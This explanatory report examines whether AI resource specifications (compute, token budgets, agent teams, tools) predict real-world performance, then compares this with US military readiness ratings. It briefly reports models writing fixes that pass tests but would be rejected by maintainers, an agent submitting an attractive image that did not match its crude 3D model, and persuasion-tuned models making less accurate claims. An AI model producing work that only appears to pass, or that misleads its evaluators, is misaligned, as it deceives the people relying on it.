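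The token budget has a large effect on estimates of time horizons, which AISI measures at an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For the leading models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models benefited more, so the larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster.

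AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some of its regular tracking. Without the limit, models would succeed so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon from its existing tasks. AISI accepts that the limit understates what the models can do, because it allows them to be compared.

Returns diminish as the token budget grows. AISI found that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. If a doubling adds 4 points, for example, gaining 4 points from a starting budget of 10 million tokens requires 10 million more, and the next 4 points require another 20 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

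*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found less favourable returns when it tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase in budget added less than the one before.

Extra spending may help AI systems less on defensive security tasks than on hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but more money and tool calls brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest BOTS v1 score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs.

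### When more thinking lowers the score

Some experiments score the final answer instead of the best of many submissions, so they can detect when extra thinking lowers accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, between 500 and 16,000 tokens to think about 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell.

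Kapoor and colleagues made 36 comparisons between lower and higher reasoning settings, using four models. In 21, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. They describe this in the abstract as higher effort reducing accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If the setting had no effect and there were no ties, about 18 of the 36 would be lower by chance, so 21 is weak evidence that the higher setting reduces accuracy. It is better evidence that the "high" label predicted gains poorly. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far less than the budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' tests.

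Extra thinking sometimes hurts because the model reaches its token limit before answering. In one condition of *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model counting items in a 100,000-token text got 22 of 30 answers right without thinking and 14 with it, but 12 of the thinking attempts reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing. In another run with the same limit but a method for extending the model's context, thinking gave higher average accuracy at every length, so whether thinking helped depended on the context setting.

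Yen and colleagues found a similar problem in their long-context tests. The thinking versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B did substantially worse than their base models. Many thinking models listed every step and used up their token budget, while others settled on a pattern that was too simple. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, found that two answers matched the last number in their data and applied that pattern to the rest. Scores sometimes rose when the limit went from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but then levelled off.

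Models also respond differently to a larger budget, so their ranking at one budget may not hold at another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports such ranking reversals and finds that overthinking depends mostly on the model, not on the question.

### Adding agents

Several agents might do better than one because they can divide the work and check each other, but they also use tokens to communicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The agents in a team worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated among themselves, or combined a coordinator with direct discussion. The researchers kept the tools and instructions the same and matched the total number of steps, so a team could not do better just by doing more work.

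The table gives the change in average performance relative to a single agent, for the worst and best kind of team on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | −35% | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | −15% | −2% |
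| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | −70% | −39% |

Using a team of agents instead of one raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63% in the best case, and lowered it in PlanCraft from 57% to 17% in the worst. Financial analysis is easy to split up, since one agent can read company filings while another looks for news. In PlanCraft, agents craft objects in Minecraft, which takes a short sequence of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

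Kim and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fits finance and PlanCraft, but the paper's averages include exceptions such as Workbench, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time and the best kind of team still did slightly better. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. Yang and Shi point out that the statistical relation behind the threshold is no longer significant after Kim and colleagues' own correction for related results.

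Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service in about 7,950 simulated conversations. They compared a single agent with a team of three agents built from the same model: one that coordinated the team and talked to the customer, one that used the database, and one that advised on company policy. They registered their plan in advance and capped the team's output tokens based on how many the single agent used.

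The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

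However, the team had a serious design flaw. Its coordinator planned without seeing the tools' technical descriptions, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. When they replaced the model that played the customer, the tie became a 10-point gain for the team. Their results are good evidence that adding agents does not guarantee an improvement, but do not show that a better-designed team would fail.

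A well-designed team of agents can make good use of a large budget of model calls. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct, dividing each problem into smaller goals and sharing their progress. With GPT-5, giving one such team more calls worked better than starting a second team, up to about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, the equivalent limit was about 22 calls.

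### What each specification can predict

A context window and a run-time budget mainly limit what a model can do. A model cannot read more at once than its window allows, though harness designers can partly get around this with compaction. An agent that uses up its token budget has to stop, even if it has not finished the task. Raising either limit helps only if the model was reaching it and can use the extra room.

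A larger budget, retained reasoning or extra agents can predict a substantial gain within one setup. If a model's cyber scores rise steadily up to 50 million tokens, it is reasonable to expect a further gain at 60 million with the same harness and similar tasks, but there is little basis for predicting the model's score on medical conversations.

The number of tools, the number of agents and the name of a reasoning setting predict little by themselves, and even the direction of their effect can change between tasks. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model that included the ability of the underlying model, the number of tools and measurements of how the agents worked together. It chose the best arrangement of agents for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained only 37% of the variation in performance across the six benchmarks. According to Yang and Shi, the statistical model's strongest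 positive predictor was how well a single agent had already done on the task, which is a test result and not a specification.

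## Whether the prediction holds on realistic work

Most of the evidence so far comes from models working alone on benchmarks. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has compared training compute with how quickly professionals work with a model's help and how good their finished work is, which are closer to real-world outcomes.

### Compute and the speed of professional work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or work without AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts, analysing experimental data and correcting a junior analyst's report on Greece's economy. Each task paid $15, or $30 if experienced professionals graded the result at least 5 out of 7, which rewarded both speed and quality.

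Access to AI clearly helped. Grades rose by about 0.6 points, and base pay per minute rose by 81% after statistical adjustments, or 50% without them. It is much less clear that models trained with more compute helped more. Among participants who used AI, ten times the training compute was associated with finishing about 5.9% sooner, or about a minute and a half on a 25-minute task. (The paper gives both 6% and 6.3%, but its regression coefficient works out to 5.9%.) The 95% confidence interval runs from a 16% reduction in time to a 6% increase, so compute may have made no difference.

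Compute alone explained only 0.2% of the variation in how long participants took. This is not directly comparable with the 32% that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro scores. Each of their data points was a model's average over a whole test, while each of Merali's was a single piece of work by one of many people with different abilities. Averaging over many workers would remove much of that noise. Still, knowing a model's compute would barely help an employer predict how long one person will take on one task.

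Merali puts more emphasis on the finding that each year of progress in the leading models cut task time by about 8%. The paper attributes 56% of this to compute and 44% to better algorithms. Compute was growing about sixfold a year, so the estimate for a tenfold increase in compute implies an annual saving of about 4.8% from compute. Merali credits the rest to algorithms.

This division is unreliable. The 8% trend treats participants without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so part of the trend is the difference between having AI and not having it. The compute estimate covers only people who used AI, and it is so uncertain that compute could account for none of the improvement or all of it.

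Researchers register their plans in advance so that readers can tell planned tests from patterns noticed later. In May 2025 Merali registered a study of white-collar work whose main analysis was the relation between compute and productivity. Under that plan, the uncertain 5.9% is closer to the main result than the 8% trend is. The plan also called for 250 professionals in five professions and 16 models, while the paper covers about twice as many people in three professions and 13 models. The paper cites a different registration, for an earlier experiment with translators.

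That experiment found a clearer effect. In Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A tenfold increase in the compute behind the model they used let them finish 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.25 points out of 7, and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

The two studies' results are closer than 12.3% and 5.9% suggest, because the studies calculated them differently. The translation study's 12.3% is the average saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time of 414 seconds. The later study's method, which produced the 5.9%, gives 8.9% for the translators, well inside the later study's confidence interval. More compute may have saved both groups a similar share of their time, with only the translation study precise enough to detect it.

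Merali divided the translators into a faster and a slower half based on a first task they did without AI. Ten times the compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1% but the faster half's by only 4.9%, a reduction that could be due to chance. A company with highly skilled translators might therefore save little time with a model that saves another company much more, even though the compute figure would be the same for both.

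### Better models without better finished work

The 2025 experiment also tested whether the work models produce on their own improves with compute. The graders marked 109 answers from 11 models on tasks that needed only analysis and writing. The table compares the effects of a tenfold increase in compute in the two studies, treating time the same way in both.

| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
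|---|---|---|
| Time taken with AI | −8.9% | −5.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Grade of the model's own work | Not reported | +0.51 points |
| Grade of the work people finished with AI | +0.25 points | −0.03 points (not statistically significant) |

People averaged about 3.5 out of 7 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. People with AI did better than the weakest models alone, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but worse than the best models alone, which averaged more than 6.

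The flat result is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on finished work runs from a loss of about 0.33 points to a gain of about 0.27. That range excludes people carrying the full 0.51-point improvement into their finished work, but it narrowly includes the 0.25 points that translators gained.

Merali suggests that people can improve on work slightly better than their own, but bring much better work down towards their own level. Alternatively, participants may not have recognised a good answer, or may have asked the model for help with only part of the task. They had an incentive to do well, since any grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and the best models usually reached that grade without help. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the remedy would depend on which is right. Training might help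 if people cannot recognise good work, and better instructions may be enough if they ask for too little.

AI also helped less with what Merali calls agentic tasks, which require several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 per minute on the analytical tasks and $0.34 on the agentic ones. Participants used a text-only chat window with limited access to tools, so they had to operate the spreadsheet themselves. Agents that can control software might help considerably more.

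The choice of model does not seem to explain this difference. Ten times the compute reduced task time by 5.4% on analytical tasks and 6.5% on agentic ones, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The limited interface is a more likely reason, although the experiment did not test a better interface.

The tasks in the 2025 study took 20 to 60 minutes and the translations took about ten, so neither study shows what happens on a project that lasts several days. On a longer project, a worker has more time to check the model's output but also more opportunities to build on its mistakes.

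### Changing people's minds

Experiments on political persuasion measure a human outcome directly, by asking people for their opinions after they read a model's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, had 24 models write messages about ten U.S. political issues and tested the messages on about 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished sharply, and the leading models barely outperformed models a tenth of their size.

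The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, making it larger adds little to its persuasiveness. A resource rating could therefore distinguish a very small model from a competent one, but it would be little help in predicting which of two competent models is more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) then compared model size with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Post-training models for persuasion increased their persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The researchers concluded that these methods were likely to matter more than increasing model size or tailoring messages to individuals.

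These are relative increases. If a model normally shifted opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would make that about 12 points and a 27% increase about 10. Both methods need far less compute than a new pre-training run, so two systems with nearly the same compute could differ substantially in persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

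The participants had agreed to read a message or talk to a model. A political campaign has to get people's attention first, and a more persuasive model would not necessarily help with that.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified gives AI models real software problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how people judge fixes to the same problems. Four maintainers, who help decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes written by five models. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

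The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement between tests and maintainers therefore comes from inconsistency among reviewers. METR adjusted for this by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's fixes pass the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would accept them on 25%, the adjusted acceptance rate is about 37%, which reduces the gap from 35 points to 23. The actual gap averaged 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it.

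Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly solve the problem, and the tests missed these failures.

A higher test score sometimes meant little progress by the maintainers' standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of fixes that maintainers would accept hardly changed. Most of the improvement in test score came from fixes that now passed but had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, almost the same as Claude Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

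METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent models may do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at release.

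### From freelance projects to whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural plans, 3D models and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

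At the index's launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave much higher rates for three newer models:

| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |

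The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by about five projects, so their order could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's lead is more convincing, but 84% of its projects fell short of the professional's work.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from both better models and a better configuration. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. They also had up to 24 hours and access to more than 30 professional applications. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center says this critic improved results, but it did not publish how much of the increase came from each change.

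More tools did not always lead to better work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not match it. Someone judging the agent by its list of tools would have counted the image generator as an advantage.

Cases like this are also difficult for AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to inspect the projects in place of human evaluators and set its pass mark using older models. The agent estimated automation rates of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, between two and three times the rates found by human evaluators. It probably overestimated because checking a 3D project requires opening and operating the right software, which current agents do badly. It still ranked the models fairly accurately, with a rank correlation of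 0.90.

Across the index's freelance projects, models did not succeed less often when the work had taken people longer, although the time-horizon measure assumes that longer work is harder for AI. Models could do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon that METR or AISI estimates from software and cyber tasks would therefore be a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can complete.

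Even a perfect score would not cover every part of most jobs, because the projects exclude physical work, direct contact with clients, and results that take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In an ordinary job, someone often has to work out what the task is and find the relevant information first.

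Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of marking criteria met, not the share of tasks finished, so a model could meet 65% of the criteria on every task without producing anything a manager would accept.

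Epoch AI has also tested newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. This is one small organisation's work, judged by its own staff. But Epoch AI maintains the index, so it has no obvious reason to make benchmark scores look like a bad guide to real work.

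Success in research also depends on expert judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors had already worked out their own answers, which may have influenced their judgement.

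### What a better resource rating could fix

A system's results on real work can fall short of its test scores because the tasks differ, because people apply a stricter standard, or because the people and organisations using the system limit the gain. A more detailed resource rating could partly help with the first problem.

A rating that listed a model's tools and run-time budget would show some of the tasks the model cannot do. For example, a model with only a text window cannot build a chart in a spreadsheet. Post-training matters a lot for persuasion, so including it in the rating would also help there, as long as the rating described what the developer trained the model to do. Listing only the amount of compute would not be enough, because training a model to write code could use as much compute as training it to persuade.

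No list of resources could have predicted that models would manage hours of digital art and fail at transcribing music. Someone had to test them on both to find that out. An analyst could then adjust the rating for each kind of work, but the improvement would come from the test results.

A stricter standard is harder to account for because it depends on who is judging the work. METR's results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 suggest that maintainers accept different proportions of passing fixes from models with similar test scores. If so, buyers can't adjust every model's test score by multiplying it by the same proportion. They would need to have their own reviewers examine a sample of each model's work, and repeat this as models and standards change.

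No rating of the AI system alone can solve the third problem. In the 2025 experiment, a rating that perfectly predicted the grade of each model's own work would have placed some models more than two points above others, but people produced work of about the same quality with all of them. To predict the quality of the finished work, an employer would also need to know how skilled the workers were, how they used the model and whether they could recognise a good answer. The translation study supports this, since translators' speed without AI helped predict how much time they would save with a better model.

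It is often hard to tell which of these problems caused a disappointing result. METR could attribute its gap to the standard because it compared maintainers' judgments with test results on the same issues. Merali could attribute the loss of quality to how people used the models because the tasks and graders stayed the same. The Remote Labor Index differs from ordinary benchmarks in both its tasks and its standard, so a low automation rate does not show whether a model was unable to do the work or fell just short of what a client would accept. A professional might fix the second kind of failure in an hour, but the first might require a better model.

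## Military readiness ratings and what units could do

AI companies rarely publish a model's resources together with its results on real work. The US military has a longer record, having rated units mainly by their resources since 1986, and evaluators have sometimes later examined what the same units could do.

The ratings come from the Status of Resources and Training System (SORTS), which compares what a unit has with what its service thinks the unit needs for its wartime mission.

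### How a unit gets its C-rating

Trunkey (2013), in *Implications of the Department of Defense Readiness Reporting System*, a working paper for the Congressional Budget Office, sets out the procedure. A unit reports a rating from 1 (most ready) to 4 (least ready) in four areas: personnel, equipment and supplies on hand, the condition of its main equipment, and training. Each rating usually depends on how much of a target the unit has reached, and the services set their own percentages. Suppose that 90% or more earns a 1, 80–89% a 2, 70–79% a 3 and anything lower a 4. An invented tank battalion might report the following:

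| Area | What the battalion has | Share of target | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 552 of 600 soldiers | 92% | P-1 |
| Equipment and supplies on hand | 970 of 1,000 items | 97% | S-1 |
| Equipment condition | 41 of 50 tanks working | 82% | R-2 |
| Training | 37 of 50 crews proficient | 74% | T-3 |

The overall C-rating is normally the worst of the four, so this battalion is C-3. A C-1 unit can carry out its full wartime mission, a C-2 unit most of it and a C-3 unit portions of it, while a C-4 unit needs more resources first. Units that are reorganising or changing their equipment can report C-5.

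The commander can then raise or lower the overall rating, but not the four ratings it is based on. For instance, if several crews were about to finish their training, the commander might report C-2. *Military Readiness* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that such changes are easy to identify and that commanders must justify them. It cites a review of Army data in which commanders had changed the rating in less than 10% of assessments. Trunkey's historical data suggest that commanders often raised their ratings, and defence officials disagreed about how often this happened and whether the rules still allowed it.

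The bands leave out a lot of detail. The battalion would still be C-3 if mechanics repaired all nine broken tanks, or if two proficient crews left, but losing a third crew would make it C-4. In a real example from GAO, units with 90% and 100% of their authorised personnel both reported P-1.

The personnel rating also does not show which soldiers are missing. The battalion's 48 vacancies could be spread evenly or include every mechanic. In some services, a soldier who lacks the right training for a post still counts as filling it.

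Training is harder to count than people or tanks. Commanders used to estimate how many more days of training their unit needed. Many units now keep a list of training tasks and record how well their members perform each one. Adding a task to the list can lower a unit's rating even though its soldiers are as good as before.

### Three brigades called up for the Gulf War

In August and September 1990 the Army sent two divisions to the Persian Gulf with almost no notice. Its plans called for National Guard brigades, made up largely of part-time soldiers, to bring both divisions up to full strength, but active brigades went instead. The Army's commander for US-based forces attributed the delay in calling up the Guard to a law that limited reservists to 180 days of active duty. In November and December the Secretary of Defense activated the 48th Infantry, 155th Armor and 256th Infantry, three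 Guard brigades of about 4,000 soldiers each.

GAO's *National Guard* (1991) compares the three brigades' reports with what the Army found when it began training them. One brigade reported C-2 for training, and its commander estimated it needed 28 days to become fully trained. The other two reported C-3 and estimated 40 days. Two weeks later, the first brigade's commander lowered its rating to C-3. One of the others rose to C-2, and the third went to C-5 because it was changing equipment.

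The Army commands responsible for training the brigades doubted even the revised ratings and made their own assessments. They relied heavily on exercises from May and July 1990, when the 48th and one battalion of the 155th trained at the National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles against a specialist opposing force. The resulting training plans ran from 91 days for the 48th to 135 days for the 256th. Even the shortest plan was more than twice the commanders' highest estimate. Much of the evidence behind the plans was several months old when the brigades mobilised.

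Trainers found many problems that a count of soldiers and vehicles would have missed. The share of soldiers who had not completed training for their assigned jobs ranged from 15% in the 155th Brigade to 19% in the 48th. Supply staff in the 48th ordered parts for the old M-60 tank although the brigade had M-1s. About a third of the soldiers in the three brigades could not deploy under Army rules because of dental problems or incomplete dental records.

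The two brigades that went to the training centre struggled to keep their vehicles running. In one, only about half of the tanks and other tracked vehicles were working on average, compared with 85–90% for active units. In peacetime, civilian employees had maintained most of the Guard's tracked vehicles at central sites, which kept the vehicles in good condition but gave the brigades' own mechanics little practice. A good equipment rating could therefore be accurate but still predict poorly how well the vehicles would run in wartime, when the civilians would no longer do the repairs.

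Gunnery also took longer than it should have. An active battalion normally needs about a week to get all its crews through a standard test against single and multiple targets. The 155th's two tank battalions took 17 and 24 days.

The trainers' own forecasts were also flawed. They thought the 48th needed work on even the most basic tasks, yet its plan was the shortest and left out leadership training that its sergeants turned out to need. The command that trained the 155th and 256th assumed their leaders were competent, then had to set up a school for them. The number of days in each plan therefore reflects how each command chose to train as well as how unprepared each brigade was. The 256th's 135 days also included time to learn to use the Bradley, a new armoured vehicle.

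The Army judged the 48th ready to deploy 90 days after mobilisation, almost exactly as planned. This supports the plan less than it appears to, because the Army had not specified what a brigade had to do to pass. Only 49% of the 48th's tank crews and 54% of its Bradley crews had qualified on the standard gunnery test, although Army doctrine expects commanders to qualify every crew. The brigade's training also used more than 4,000 active soldiers, and the Army might not be able to spare so many in another war. The Army made no such judgement about the 155th, which finished its planned training, or the 256th, which did not.

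None of the three brigades went to war, so the case compares commanders' reports with performance in evaluated training, not in combat. GAO's *National Guard* (1998) summarises a comparison in GAO's *Army Training* (1992) between the Guard brigades and the active brigades that replaced them. The active brigades were better on almost every objective measure of individual and unit skill when they deployed. The Guard brigades improved during their extra training but did not catch up.

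The Department of Defense thought that GAO had generally overstated the effect of the brigades' difficulties. It pointed out that 297 Guard units deployed to the region, and that the brigades and similar-sized groups among them deployed an average of 31 days after mobilisation. The units that deployed included artillery brigades and hospitals, whereas the three brigades that stayed behind had to coordinate tanks and infantry on the move, which the department describes as the Army's hardest leadership task. Readiness reports may therefore have been less misleading for other kinds of unit, but how quickly those units deployed does not show whether their reports were accurate.

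All three brigades' estimates were far too low. It is unclear whether the estimates put the brigades in the right order, because individual ratings are classified and GAO does not say which brigade reported 28 days.

### The same underestimate in 2000

The Army introduced "enhanced" National Guard brigades in 1993 as a backup for its active forces. GAO's *Army National Guard* (2000) found that these brigades still estimated they would need 42 days or less of training after a call-up, although experience from the Gulf War and a 1996 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, indicated 70–80 days. By that measure, even an estimate of the full 42 days was about four to five weeks too low.

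Only 3 of the 15 brigades reported that their platoons had met the training goals for certain essential manoeuvres, and only 10 of 24 mechanised battalions met gunnery standards. The brigades did better at training individual soldiers, whose completion rates for job and leadership courses had risen by 10 to 15 percentage points since 1993–94.

Some brigade officials told GAO they felt pressure to report 42 days or fewer because a higher figure would mean a low readiness rating. The reporting system made it easy to report a low figure because it relied mainly on commanders' opinions and did not require objective criteria.

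This kind of pressure is more harmful than a consistent error. If every brigade reported half the days it needed, a planner could double the figures. But if one brigade needs 45 days and another needs 90, and both report 42, the planner cannot tell from the reports which one needs more time.

The 70–80 day figure is also an estimate for brigades in general. Some may have needed more or less time, and nobody tested the estimate by mobilising all 15.

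### Ready for what?

A C-rating covers only the mission a unit exists to perform, so a tank battalion rated C-2 might be well prepared to fight other tanks but poorly prepared to guard a city. SORTS also had a field for a unit's current assignment, but Trunkey notes that it held only a single number and that units used it inconsistently.

In 1999 Congress told the Department of Defense to build a system that would measure the armed forces' ability to carry out national strategy in an "objective, accurate, and timely manner". The department established the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS) in 2002. Commanders use it to give a mission capability rating of "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" for their unit's ability to carry out particular missions and the tasks essential to each. The tasks come with conditions, such as the weather or the local political situation, and standards, such as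 a 90% success rate.

In a 2009 review, GAO concluded that the new DRRS measures covered more missions than the old SORTS measures but were less objective, less precise and no more timely. DRRS had three grades where SORTS had four. SORTS also had a fixed rule for combining its ratings, so anyone could check a report against it. For example, a unit rated P-1 for personnel and T-4 for training should be rated C-4 overall.

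DRRS let commanders decide how to combine task ratings into a mission rating. One commander rated a command "qualified" for a mission even though most of the supposedly essential tasks were rated "no". Other commanders gave the same rating when many tasks were rated "yes" and one or more were rated "qualified". A planner who saw only the mission ratings would have treated these commands as equally ready.

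A subjective measure can still be more accurate than an objective one, and GAO did not check whether either kind of rating matched what units could do. Four years later, Trunkey regarded commanders' judgement as an advantage of DRRS because it could reflect things like morale that do not appear in a count of people and equipment. Finding out which view is right would require comparing both kinds of rating with results from realistic exercises. The department had planned to abolish the SORTS scores but decided to keep them inside DRRS.

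### When resource and mission ratings disagree

The department kept both resource ratings (the C-ratings) and mission capability ratings, so GAO could compare them. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021) covers fiscal years 2017 to 2019 and reports on "mission areas", which are groups of similar forces such as fighter jets or attack submarines. According to the report's accessible edition, resource ratings improved in 10 of the 19 areas and mission capability ratings improved in 5. So in at least five areas, the resource rating improved but the mission capability rating did not.

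*Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2023), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, extended the comparison to 2021. The table combines GAO's earlier results with the later ones given in Inside Defense's *GAO report offers mixed review force readiness*.

| Domain | Resource rating, 2017–19 | Mission rating, 2017–19 | Resource rating, 2017–21 | Mission rating, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
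| Ground | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Sea | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Air | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Space | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Cyber | Up | Down | Not covered | Not covered |

These are averages for whole domains, and some mission areas moved in the opposite direction from their domain's average. For example, five mission areas improved in mission capability between 2017 and 2019, but the ground domain contains only three of the 19 areas, so at least two of the improvements were in other domains.

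Both ratings are commanders' reports, not test results. Commanders are supposed to consider observed performance when they give a mission capability rating, but they also weigh resources and use their own judgement. GAO did not check either rating against exercise results, so its comparison is good evidence that the two ratings can move in opposite directions, but not of which was more accurate.

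The disagreement has several possible explanations. Units may receive people and equipment before they learn to use them well, although a short delay would not easily explain a gap that lasted from 2017 to 2021. Commanders may have judged their units more strictly after the 2018 National Defense Strategy turned the military's attention towards China and Russia. The services' targets may also have contributed. Three of the four services wanted between 66% and 80% of their forces to be C-1 or C-2, but officials told GAO that none had a goal for mission capability. Commanders therefore had more reason to improve or overstate their resource ratings.

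The size of the disagreement is also unknown. GAO had to omit the detailed ratings from its public report because they are classified, so an "increase" could be large or very small. The forces it selected were not a representative sample of the military either.

### How the ratings come to mislead

How often F-35 fighters count as available depends on which missions they must be able to perform. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 the jets could perform at least one of their missions 44% of the time, but all of them only 25% of the time. These figures measure aircraft availability and are not C-ratings. A commander who needed the jets for one particular mission could not rely on either figure. Preparedness scores for countries have a similar problem, since a country may be ready for one kind of outbreak and not another.

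A force can also receive extra resources that add no capability. Air Force officials blamed part of the F-35's decline in readiness in 2025 on new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays. These deliveries enlarged the fleet but lowered the share of it that was ready.

Counting rules can also hide shortages. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2025), later testimony to the same subcommittee, describes Navy data that counted some junior sailors as filling posts that required more senior ones, so a ship could appear to have enough people but lack the experience it needed. When GAO surveyed ships' executive officers, 63% said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors assigned to their ships.

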